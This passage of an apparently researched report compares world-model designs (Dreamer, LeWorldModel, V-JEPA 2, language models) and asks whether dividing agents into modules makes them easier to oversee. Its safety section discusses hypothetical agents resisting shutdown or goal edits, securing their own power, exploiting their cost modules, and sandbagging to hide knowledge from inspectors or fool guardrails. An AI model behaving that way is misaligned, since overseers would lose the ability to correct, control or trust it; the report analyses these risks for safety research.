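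### Predicting codes instead of pixels

Blocking the image signal removes two things at once: the demand to reproduce pixels, and most of the information that isn't about reward. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, separated them. Their agent is a version of DreamerV3 that never learns from reconstruction. It has an additional code u, computed directly from the image, and learns to predict the next u from its memory. The prediction û is trained to point in the same direction as the actual code:

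L = −cos(u, û)

If the actual code is (3, 4) and the prediction is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A perfect match gives 1. Hauri and Zenke stop the encoder from giving every image the same code by not letting the prediction error change the target code directly and by having the predictor learn faster than the encoder.

They tested the agent in Crafter, a simplified version of the building game *Minecraft*, with one million steps of play. The Crafter score favors breadth, so an agent gains more by reaching a new achievement in 1% of its games than by raising the success rate of an old one from 90% to 100%.

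| Agent | What shapes the representation, besides predicting game endings | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | Both codes and reward | 16.2% |
| DreamerV3 | Images, code z and reward | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward blocked | Both codes | 12.7% |
| MuDreamer | Reward, value, past actions and code z | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the mismatch term for z | Code u and reward | 6.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without prediction of u | Code z and reward | 3.2% |

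The difference between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and DreamerV3 collected more total reward (11.7 against 9.8). Dreamer-CDP therefore roughly matches DreamerV3 on this benchmark, with no clear improvement.

The score drops to 3.2% for the same reason that DreamerV2 collapsed on Atari. This version has neither images nor the new code to learn from. Together, the results suggest that the representation needs a detailed target that changes with every observation, but that the target doesn't have to be pixels. Reward also played a larger role here than in the Atari test. Blocking it lowered Dreamer-CDP's score by about a fifth, even though the code still had a rich target to predict.

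### Codes for planning and codes for a policy

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether adding reconstruction helps. In both, the representation learned mainly by predicting its own future codes.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder and a predictor on recorded images and actions, without any rewards. Their objective has only two parts:

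L = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λR

The first part is the error in predicting the next code. The penalty R keeps the codes from becoming identical by pushing them toward a bell-shaped distribution along 1,024 random directions. The model has 15 million adjustable connections and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor.

It has no actor or critic. To act, it receives a picture of the goal and looks for a sequence of actions whose predicted final code is as close as possible to the goal's code:

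cost = ‖ẑ(end) − z(goal)‖²

It starts with 300 random sequences, keeps the best 30, generates new ones similar to those, and repeats this up to 30 times. In a task where the agent had to push a T-shaped block into a target position, it succeeded 96% of the time, but only 86% when Maes and colleagues also trained the encoder to reconstruct images. The success rate with reconstruction varied by about 7.5 points between training runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

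*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built on this model but used it to train a policy. A large pretrained policy, which stays frozen, converts camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A small additional policy practices in the world model to learn how to correct those movements. Here the small policy improved more when the world model had also learned to reconstruct images.

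Tang and colleagues suggest that a planner needs a different code from a policy and its critic. The planner benefits from a compact code without unnecessary visual detail, while the policy and critic may need more information about the state of each object.

Extra detail in the code can make the planner choose a worse plan. Suppose one number in the code gives the block's position and another gives the brightness of a shadow. Plan A leaves the block 1 unit from its target but matches the shadow in the goal picture. Plan B places the block perfectly but gets the shadow's brightness wrong by 2 units. The planner's cost formula gives plan A a cost of 1² + 0² = 1 and plan B a cost of 0² + 2² = 4, so the planner chooses plan A, even though plan B places the block better. A policy network could learn to give the shadow a weight of zero, so extra detail does the policy little harm, but no weight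 can recover a detail that the encoder has left out.

This also means a code can contain the right information and still be poor for planning. In a simple two-room task, an older model planned better than LeWorldModel, even though the agent's position could be read equally accurately from both models' codes. Maes and colleagues conclude that something other than missing information must explain the difference, such as the predictor or the planning procedure.

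The two studies don't prove that planning and policy learning need different codes, because the studies also differ in other ways. Pushing a flat block is visually simpler than the robot tasks, which use several cameras. Tang's team also trained the decoder on codes that the model had predicted many steps ahead, so reconstruction may have helped by making the predictions more accurate. A separate detector used the codes to classify imagined attempts as successes or failures, so more detailed codes may have made the policy's rewards more reliable. Researchers could settle the question by training one encoder with reconstruction and one without, then using each for both planning and policy learning on the same tasks.

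### Agents with no world model

Model-free agents learn values or a policy directly from experience, without predicting the next state. This makes them the natural baseline for testing whether a world model is worth including. The table compares them with the Dreamer agents.

| Tasks | Agents compared | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 Atari games | DreamerV2; Rainbow and IQN | 200 million frames each | Median 2.15; 1.47 and 1.29 |
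| 30 tasks in 3D mazes and rooms | DreamerV3; IMPALA and R2D2+ | 100 million steps; 1 billion steps | DreamerV3 ahead |
| 16 games with randomized levels | DreamerV3; PPG | 50 million frames each | About equal |
| Finding a diamond in *Minecraft* | DreamerV3; IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO | 100 million steps each | 9.1; 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 of about 12 points |

(DreamerV2's median is higher here than in the signal-blocking test because that test used a slightly earlier version.)

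The Dreamer agents usually learned more from the same experience, and this did not always take more computing. DreamerV2 and Rainbow each needed about 10 days on one graphics processor for an Atari game. In *Minecraft*, all ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, but none of the model-free agents did. Each DreamerV3 agent trained for about nine days on one processor. At the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of its games. VPT, an earlier agent that imitated human players and then practiced with reward, needed 720 processors for nine days to obtain diamonds, but its keyboard and mouse controls were more complex than DreamerV3's.

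Model-free agents still match or beat DreamerV3 on some games. PPO, a standard model-free method, scored almost three times as much as DreamerV3 in the Atari game *Road Runner*. PPG matched DreamerV3 on the randomized games, though its designers had tuned it for that benchmark.

DreamerV3's main advantage is the range of tasks it can learn. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, report that it outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Engineers didn't have to adjust the learning method for each task, but each task still had its own agent, with its own world model.

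A world model can also learn from recordings when real practice is impossible. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that their later agent Dreamer 4 was the first to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* after learning only from recorded data.

All the model-free agents in the table date from before 2025, so these results don't show how a world model compares with the best model-free methods now. Tang and colleagues made a newer but narrower comparison. They gave each method the same frozen robot policy and 100 practice runs, then measured success on four groups of simulated tasks. The frozen policy alone averaged 72.8% success. Model-free practice raised this to 81.0%, practice in a Dreamer-style world model to 82.0%, and practice in their own world model to 86.0%.

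The world-model methods' advantage seems to come more from imagined practice than from a better representation. They also learned from 200 recorded runs per task, which might explain the advantage, but a model-free version that used the world model's representation, and so benefited indirectly from those recordings, averaged only 79.4%. The comparison left out model-free methods that retrain the whole robot policy, such as SimpleVLA-RL, so it doesn't show that a world model beats the strongest model-free methods.

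### How much reward to mix in

Taken strictly, Doya's scheme implies that the representation should learn nothing from reward. LeWorldModel learns its representation without reward and plans well, so reward is not necessary for a useful representation. But Maes and colleagues varied reconstruction, not reward, so their results can't show whether adding a reward signal would have helped.

When researchers varied whether reward shaped the representation, the effect depended on the task. Blocking reward's influence on the representation made little overall difference to DreamerV2 but hurt Dreamer-CDP. In Zhao's grid experiment, agents whose representations had formed without the value error performed worse, though their encoders had also learned only from random behavior. These results don't support a general rule of keeping reward from shaping the representation.

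Task signals are most useful when much of the input is irrelevant. Burchi and Timofte replaced the backgrounds of simulated control tasks with unrelated videos. DreamerV3's representation encoded the background and sometimes left out information needed for the task. MuDreamer, which learns its representation from reward, value and past actions but not from images, performed better. But MuDreamer scored only 7.3% in Crafter, where rewards are rare, which Hauri and Zenke attribute to the weak signal that actions provide in that game.

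Mixing learning signals can also improve an agent that starts from reward. EfficientZero added a self-supervised objective to MuZero, whose representation had learned only from reward, value and policy. EfficientZero learned faster, and it held the record on an Atari benchmark limited to two hours of play when Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with other agents. It also included other improvements to MuZero, so the added objective may not explain all of the gain.

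A representation learned without reward should have its greatest advantage when the goal changes, because it wasn't trained to discard details that the old goal didn't require. Hafner and colleagues suggest this is why some Atari scores rose when they blocked the reward signal. But each of their agents kept the same goal throughout, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the goal changes. A better test would be to train two representations, one with reward and one without, then give both agents a new goal in the same world and measure how much more practice each needs.

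## How large systems in use divide the work

Dreamer and the agents compared with it are research systems, and most of them learn one task at a time. The most capable general systems of late 2026 are large language models, and their developers mention no separate part for modeling the world when describing how they train them. This is the strongest objection to the idea that a capable agent needs built-in modules. But the evidence comes from finished products rather than controlled experiments, and developers publish few details.

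### What developers disclose

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of a word. Most are transformers, in which the calculation at each token can use all the tokens before it.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason at length before they answer, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card's section on training doesn't give the network's architecture or size. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the audio and video is used only as transcripts or captions.

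Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar sequence, in which pretraining comes first and further training then turns the model into an assistant. The two products have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, describes the model as a transformer with a "mixture of experts", which contains many sub-networks and learns to send each token through only a few of them. The network can therefore have more connections without needing more computation for each token. The experts are not modules in this report's sense, because they generally have no teaching signals of their own. A language model's experts and the routing between them learn mainly from one overall error, whereas in MOSAIC each pair's own prediction error set its share of control.

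The division of labor is easier to see in the software around the network. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes deployed agents as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. Control flow determines which step comes next and when to retry or stop, which is part of the configurator's role in LeCun's proposal. Upreti and colleagues say that current designs usually lack a further layer to monitor the whole run. Memory stores and control programs are mostly ordinary software, so splitting the work this way does not split the learning among the parts.

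### Three teaching signals in sequence

A defender of the three-way proposal can reply that these systems still learn in different ways, but at different times rather than in different parts.

Pretraining is self-supervised. For a sequence of tokens x, the network reduces the error

L = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A token that it had considered 50% likely adds 0.69 to the error, and one that it had considered 10% likely adds 2.30.

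*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that predicting the next token can teach a network several functions. Suppose the text records someone's work at a computer in the order goal, observation, action, new observation. Predicting the action teaches the network what a person would do, which is a policy, and predicting the new observation teaches it what the action causes, which is a world model. When a sentence puts the result first, as in "The file is gone because Ana deleted it," predicting the end teaches the network to infer an action from its result, which is an inverse model.

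Developers usually train the network next on examples of good responses, which it learns to reproduce token by token. This is supervised learning because the example supplies the correct token at each step. OpenAI's summary mentions examples of knowledge work created by experienced professionals, but not the stage of training that uses them.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The network attempts a task and receives a score. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, use a method that needs no critic. It samples several attempts at the same task and compares each score S with the group's average μ, relative to the spread σ:

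A = (S − μ) / σ

If one of four attempts scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. The group's average replaces the critic's estimate of the expected score.

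Training on reward would accomplish little without the earlier stages. A network choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. After pretraining, the network succeeds often enough for training on reward to make successful attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning is separate enough from the rest of training that a company can halt it on its own. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large one on August 28 under new safety requirements.

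This sequence partly fits Doya's claim about learning rules, since the system learns from three kinds of teaching signal. It doesn't fit the claim about hardware, because all three signals can change the same connections. The signals also don't each train a separate function, since pretraining teaches the network to represent, predict and choose at the same time. Engineers usually let later training change what the network learned earlier, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber froze it. Reward can therefore reshape the representation, which was impossible with the frozen encoder in Zhao's grid experiment, but later training can also damage earlier knowledge.

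### Learning after release

A brain uses all its ways of learning throughout life. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, by contrast, learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. Human experts choose the data, the order of the training stages and when to stop, so much of the work of learning happens outside the system.

An agent can still adapt while its connections stay fixed. A language model's activity depends on everything in its current context, so it can adjust to feedback within a task, much as the simulated prefrontal network solved Harlow's problem with frozen connections. Agents can also store notes, which Upreti and colleagues count as part of the world model if the agent can use them to choose, check or revise an action. For example, an agent could note that a website's search button is broken and use that note to choose a different action, without any change to its network.

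*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard by distinguishing three kinds of world model. A predictor forecasts one step, a simulator chains steps together to compare plans, and an evolver revises its own model when predictions keep failing. In systems now in use, a note can correct one fact, but broad revision usually requires engineers to retrain the network. OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on users' settings, so one model's conversations can improve its successor.

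### What a language model knows about consequences

The theorem that general agents contain world models shows that an outsider could extract a world model from a sufficiently general agent, but not that the agent can plan with it. Researchers often study what a network represents by training a probe, a small separate model, to predict a particular fact from the network's activity.

Zhu's example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe could recover the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When researchers changed that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. The network was therefore using the information, which a probe alone can't establish. But Othello is unusually easy to model because it has a small board and fixed rules.

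Evidence from broader tests is more mixed. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which language models predicted well over a few steps but less reliably and consistently over many. Zhu warns that pretraining on text doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or long interactions. Both points fit the proof in *World Models in Pieces* that a competent agent's world model can be accurate in some places and wrong in others.

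Newer models may no longer have some of these limits. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Such a score probably requires some ability to predict what actions will do, but that ability could come from one coherent model or from many partial ones.

### Predicting before acting

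Engineers can also deliberately build prediction into a language-model agent. One approach is to train a separate simulator. Before the agent takes an action, such as clicking a button on a website, the simulator can describe the page that would probably appear, and the agent can compare it with the predicted results of other actions. Zhu lists WebDreamer and WebWorld as examples. The other approach is to have the agent make the prediction itself.

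Li and colleagues tested the second approach on the design of drug-like molecules. A language model with 8 billion connections proposed a molecule and predicted five of its properties, such as how hard it would be to make. A separate program then calculated the properties and combined them into a score. Each method could test 3,000 molecules. The table gives the best molecule's score, averaged over five runs, and the variation between runs.

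| How the model worked | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One round per proposal | 4.09 ± 0.20 | 4.15 ± 0.23 |
| Several rounds with tools | 4.07 ± 0.11 | 4.33 ± 0.09 |
| Several rounds with tools, plus reinforcement learning | Not tested | 4.39 ± 0.13 |

Prediction made a clear difference only when the model worked over several rounds. One likely reason is that it could then compare its prediction with the result and use the mismatch in its next proposal. Most of the gain came without further training. The network apparently already had useful knowledge about molecules, and asking it for a prediction made it use that knowledge. The further gain from reinforcement learning was small compared with the variation between runs.

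During reinforcement learning, the reward for each molecule combined its score s with the accuracy of the forecast:

r = (1 − α)s + α(1 − D)

D is the size of the prediction error and α is the weight on accuracy. With α at 0.2, a molecule that scores 0.8 and has a prediction error of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.78. The formula combines the errors in several properties into one number, so the network doesn't get the separate, directed errors that supervised learning would provide. If α were too high, the agent could also get high rewards by proposing dull molecules whose properties are easy to predict. In DreamerV2, there was a similar risk of learning codes that are easy to predict but useless.

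The experiment supports prediction within a single network, but it has two limits. First, the model predicted the qualities of a proposal rather than the next state of a changing world, which in Doya's terms is closer to the reward model R than to the world model F. Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where the next state matters more, and the score rose from 30.0 to 43.6. Second, none of their comparisons included an agent with a separate world model, so the results show that prediction can help but not whether it works better inside the policy than outside it.

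### Two designs for robots

General models are now used for robots as well. Google DeepMind (2026) built Gemini Robotics ER 2 on its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini Robotics ER 2 reasons about space and physical events, but its output is text, so another system has to turn that text into movements.

The policies that produce movements are often vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to a short series of actions. Lu and colleagues point out that most of these policies don't explicitly predict how different actions would change the scene. World-action models use the same images and instruction to predict actions, but also predict future observations.

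The additional prediction gives the network much more to learn from, as LeCun's cake comparison suggests. Zhu notes that a command to a robot arm may contain only seven numbers, six for the position and angle of the hand and one for the gripper. A 256-by-256-pixel color image contains 196,608 numbers, about 28,000 times as many.

Fast-WAM, a world-action model that Zhu uses as an example, learns to predict video during training but can choose actions without generating future frames. It performs about as well as systems that generate both future frames and actions. In this design, prediction may help mainly by shaping the representation.

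Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, instead uses a separate world model for planning. Meta first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video without action data, by predicting the codes of hidden parts of each video. It then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, which also takes the robot's actions as input, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Like LeWorldModel, the system plans by searching for actions that lead to the code of a goal picture, and it replans after each action.

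Lu and colleagues warn that planning with a separate model can be too slow for rapid control and is sensitive to the model's errors. A world-action model doesn't search for a plan, but it may only copy the demonstrations it was trained on. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes systems that use a predicted future to reproduce demonstrated behavior from systems that compare the futures of different actions to find a better one.

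Suppose people in the training recordings almost always lift a full glass slowly. A model that imitates them will predict a slow lift and no spill. A robot can discover that a slightly faster lift is also safe if it can accurately predict the result of an action those people rarely took and has a reason to prefer the faster result. A joint model could be trained to do this too, so the systems differ in how they use their predictions as well as in how many parts they have.

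### Imagined success

Planning also fails if the world model is too optimistic. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare predicted videos with what happened when real robots took the same actions. In one example, the robot failed to grasp a piece of fruit, but the model generated a convincing video of a successful grasp. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) explains that the encoder, predictor and decoder each learn from a limited range of situations, and any of them can fail outside that range.

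*MiraBench* (2026) measured this bias in three models by having people judge generated videos. In a second test, the prompt introduced something that should make the task fail.

| Model | Videos judged | Judged too optimistic | Showed success despite the cause of failure | Visual quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B | 30 | 83.3% | 60.0% | 2.20 |
| Happy Horse | 29 | 62.1% | 37.9% | 1.76 |
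| Wan2.1-14B | 29 | 3.4% | 0.0% | 3.52 |

The samples are small, and the optimism figures include uncertain judgments, which were common for Happy Horse because its videos were often unclear. But the gap between the first and last models is too large to be due to sampling error.

A planner makes this problem worse because it looks for the action with the best predicted result. Suppose a robot considers five grasps that would all fail, and its model has an independent 60% chance of wrongly predicting success for each. The chance that it predicts success for at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited its world model in the same way when it learned moves that made imaginary fireballs disappear.

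The models in this comparison are a robot world model and video generators, and the figures show that models without a built-in policy can be badly overoptimistic. The comparison includes no joint world-action models, so it doesn't show whether they are better or worse. They might be especially optimistic, because a model that learns from successful demonstrations sees few failures.

### Why success doesn't isolate the layout

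The best model in that comparison also had the best visual quality and, judging by the model names, about seven times as many connections as the worst. Its accuracy could come from its size, data or design. Conclusions drawn from leading language models have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra learned from trillions of tokens, while V-JEPA 2 learned to predict the effects of a robot's actions from a few dozen hours of recordings. A difference in ability between them is weak evidence about whether a world model should be separate.

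Single networks may also lead for practical reasons. Text is plentiful, and one network can learn from all of it with one objective, whereas recordings that pair actions with their results are scarce and expensive. A modular system might do as well with the same data and computing power, but testing this at the scale of the leading models would be extremely expensive.

The success of these systems is still strong evidence that high general ability doesn't require a separately trained world model, unless developers have left one out of their published accounts. It is much weaker evidence that a single network is the best design. Google DeepMind says that changes in architecture contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over earlier models, which suggests that architecture matters. But the company doesn't quantify their contribution or give details, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes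 divided the network's work more sharply or combined more of it.

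## Whether division makes a system easier to check and direct

Even if a single network can do everything a divided system can, some researchers prefer the divided one because they expect it to be safer. They make three claims that need separate tests. People could inspect a distinct world model to see what an agent expects to happen. They could fix or edit a distinct objective. They could also use a predictor alone, without any part that chooses actions.

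### A cost that engineers can edit

LeCun's design relies mainly on a separate objective. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) describes a talk whose title refers to AI systems that "are steerable and safe". The agent's cost function has two parts, and only one of them, the critic, learns from experience. Engineers write the other part, which measures immediate harm and which Meta AI calls "immutable". LeCun keeps this part fixed because learning might change it in ways that lead to bad behavior.

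The online essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* describes how people might steer such an agent. The configurator could adjust only the weights w of a few built-in drives, each with its own cost c:

total cost = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Suppose a delivery robot's cost is the minutes a trip takes plus w times the number of people who have to step out of its way. One route takes 5 minutes and disturbs three people, and another takes 9 minutes and disturbs nobody. With w at 1, the robot takes the first route, because its total is 8 and the other's is 9. Raising w to 2 brings the first route's total to 11, so the robot switches to the second. A network trained end to end on reward would have no single number like w to change. The divided agent's critic, however, learned to predict costs under the old w, so it has to relearn after every change unless it predicts the time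 and disturbance costs separately.

### An innate part that guides learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, draws a similar boundary in the brain between a large part that learns during life and an innate part that guides it with reward and other teaching signals. The cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia all learn, so all three of Doya's modules would belong to the learning part.

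In *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, Byrnes explains how simple innate wiring can train complex skills. Genes can connect the eye's touch sensors to the blinking circuit, so that a touch signals that the eye should have blinked. The signal comes too late for that blink, but it can train a circuit to respond to warning signs that genes can't specify in advance, such as a shout of "Watch out!" Byrnes tentatively places this supervised learning in the cerebellum and the amygdala, a structure involved in fear.

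In an AI built this way, engineers would write only the innate part, which would guide how the rest learns. But separate modules can work against each other. Byrnes gives the example of a person who enjoys being frightened. After the person watches a horror film several times, the amygdala learns that the film is harmless, so the person buys a new one. On this account, the cortex learns to set off a false alarm in another module because the alarm is rewarding. An AI's planner might likewise learn to trigger errors in its cost module.

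### Objectives that go wrong

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that nobody knows what to put in the innate part of the AI LeCun proposes. Some of the drives LeCun suggests, such as curiosity and avoiding a low battery, could set the agent against its operators. For example, an agent driven to avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it expects that people might not recharge it.

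Removing these drives would not be enough. Byrnes thinks an AI may need curiosity to work at all, and almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and prevent changes to its goals. The agent might therefore resist the edits that a separate cost is supposed to allow.

LeCun also suggests drives that reward the agent for people's company, praise and happiness. Byrnes imagines building them by having people rate video frames for interaction, joy, company, praise and pain, training a network to predict the ratings, and freezing it inside the cost module. Suppose the agent's score adds the first four ratings and subtracts the pain rating. A pleasant conversation might score 10 + 7 + 10 + 3 − 1, or 29. In Byrnes's worst case, the AI straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, and they thank it for continuing. That scene would score 10 + 10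 + 10 + 10 − 0, or 40. Freezing the network prevents the score from drifting but also preserves this error.

The critic has a related weakness, because it has to judge plans unlike any in its experience. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the critic's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will seem 1.5 better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 will seem 3.2 better. A more thorough search therefore finds larger errors. The critic may also have learned to value the wrong thing. If clean rooms were always brightly lit in training, a cleaning robot's critic might learn to value bright light, and its training scores wouldn't reveal the mistake.

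*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, defends a changed version of LeCun's design. It concedes that the result would not be provably safe, but says that other practical approaches, including training on human feedback, are not provably safe either. This amounts to claiming that the design is no worse than the alternatives, which is weaker than claiming that division makes it safer.

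According to comments on the essay about LeCun's design, LeCun favors trial and improvement, with safeguards that let people recover if an AI behaves badly. Byrnes replies that designers of something comparable to a new intelligent species should first work out how to make it care about people or stay under their control.

### Reading a plan before the agent acts

The *Safety Implications* essay presents a more hopeful view of inspection. The agent plans explicitly, so each choice can be traced to a prediction that the plan would lead to a low-cost state. If people could interpret the predicted states, they could block any plan predicted to lead to a catastrophe. With a policy network, they would have to infer the agent's aim from the network's internal activity.

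The states are the hard part to interpret because the world model learns its code by reducing prediction error, which doesn't require the code's numbers to match human concepts. One comment on the essay describes interpretability in this design as extraordinarily hard, though still easier than in other designs. The essay also warns that if all the parts train together, the world model or the configurator might begin to learn a policy of its own. Another comment replies that engineers can tailor each module's structure and learning algorithm narrowly to its job.

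Reading the plan beforehand also won't reveal a problem if the world model is wrong, as when it predicts a successful grasp but the robot drops the fruit. The whole system can also be unsafe even if each part works well on its own. The essay compares the design to a self-driving car, whose components engineers can debug separately but whose interactions require enormous amounts of testing. It cites a rule of thumb that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so 99.99% reliability would cost 100 times as much as 99%.

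### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building an AI that does not pursue goals. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, ways to act and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and would act only by reporting probabilities.

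During pretraining, a language model also only predicts. But it predicts what people write, and people have goals and sometimes deceive. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, and separately estimate whether the sentence is true.

The system would also avoid committing to one theory. It would weight each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is, with every extra bit needed to state a theory halving its initial weight. To judge an action, it would average over the theories:

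P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one predicts no harm while the other predicts a 40% chance of harm. The average is 20%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would block the action. A system that used only the first theory would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that this caution would also protect against "false treasures", opportunities that exist only in the model, like those Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited. But averaging over theories helps only if some theory with reasonable weight predicts the danger, and they acknowledge that the search for theories can miss good ones.

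People could read the theories, which the system would state in words or formal logic. But the inference machine is a neural network, and its quick answers would often remain opaque. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but can't explain a fast intuition about how the water will move. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but the quick answers would still come from the network rather than from the readable theories.

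### What the safety proof covers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the design. Its central requirement is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, although the predictor can still learn to forecast consequences.

A guardrail then compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, p₁, with the probability if it withholds the answer, p₀:

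increase in log-odds = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the increase is 0.70. A guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

The predictor itself estimates these probabilities, so a bad predictor could fool the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the risk of harm above a chosen limit. Their theorem is

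P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

When untrained predictors are grouped by the size of their prediction error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

They expect R to be tiny because a harm that takes many steps would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on these two expectations, which the paper supports with arguments but not measurements.

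The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor. The network might also hold knowledge that it can't express in words, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved.

Neither Scientist AI paper reports an experiment that measures whether division makes a system safer, so their case is theoretical. Researchers could test it directly by training a divided and an undivided agent to the same level of skill on a task that contains a rare, hidden hazard. They would then compare how often inspectors with equal time stop each agent before it causes harm.

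### When the caller supplies the goal

A simple program can turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly querying it for what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Bengio and colleagues described this danger in 2025. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI, their proposed predictor, check each answer and withhold dangerous ones, and using security measures and laws to limit deliberate misuse. They say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

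A single answer could also cause harm. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that, if someone asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could reject that plan only if it detected the danger.

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic argues that the differences between Scientist AI and reinforcement learning disappear at high levels of ability. One reply is that the more training depends on outcomes, the more likely it is to create a dangerous agent. This claim is more modest than a guarantee of safety and easier to defend, and it is still a reason to prefer a predictor.

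A system's predictions can influence events even if the system has no goal. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but a prediction that the bank is sound may also come true. The 2025 proposal would ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the answer has no effect. This removes the influence but makes the prediction less useful to anyone who plans to act on it. In the 2026 version, the program around the predictor chooses among self-fulfilling answers using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

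Bengio now believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. The 2026 theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers only the predictor. Wiblin also reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late, because AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. As of 2025, researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

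*AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one of several layers. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, the predictor would forecast the consequences and a separate layer would compare them with preset limits. Independent verification and operational controls would add protection if the predictor were wrong.

### Recovering a world model from an undivided agent

People may be able to inspect an agent's knowledge even if its design isn't divided. Richens and colleagues developed a method that extracts a world model from an agent's choices alone. It works best on agents that are good at long sequences of goals, which could also do the most damage if their aims were mistaken. Researchers could then use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agent's goal from the extracted model and the agent's policy. They may need to know how the agent would act in several environments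 to identify the goal fully.

The extracted model describes how the world works, but an inspector also needs to know what the agent believes, especially where it is mistaken. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's beliefs if the agent acts nearly optimally according to them. An agent that deliberately chose badly during the test would violate that assumption and could hide what it knew.

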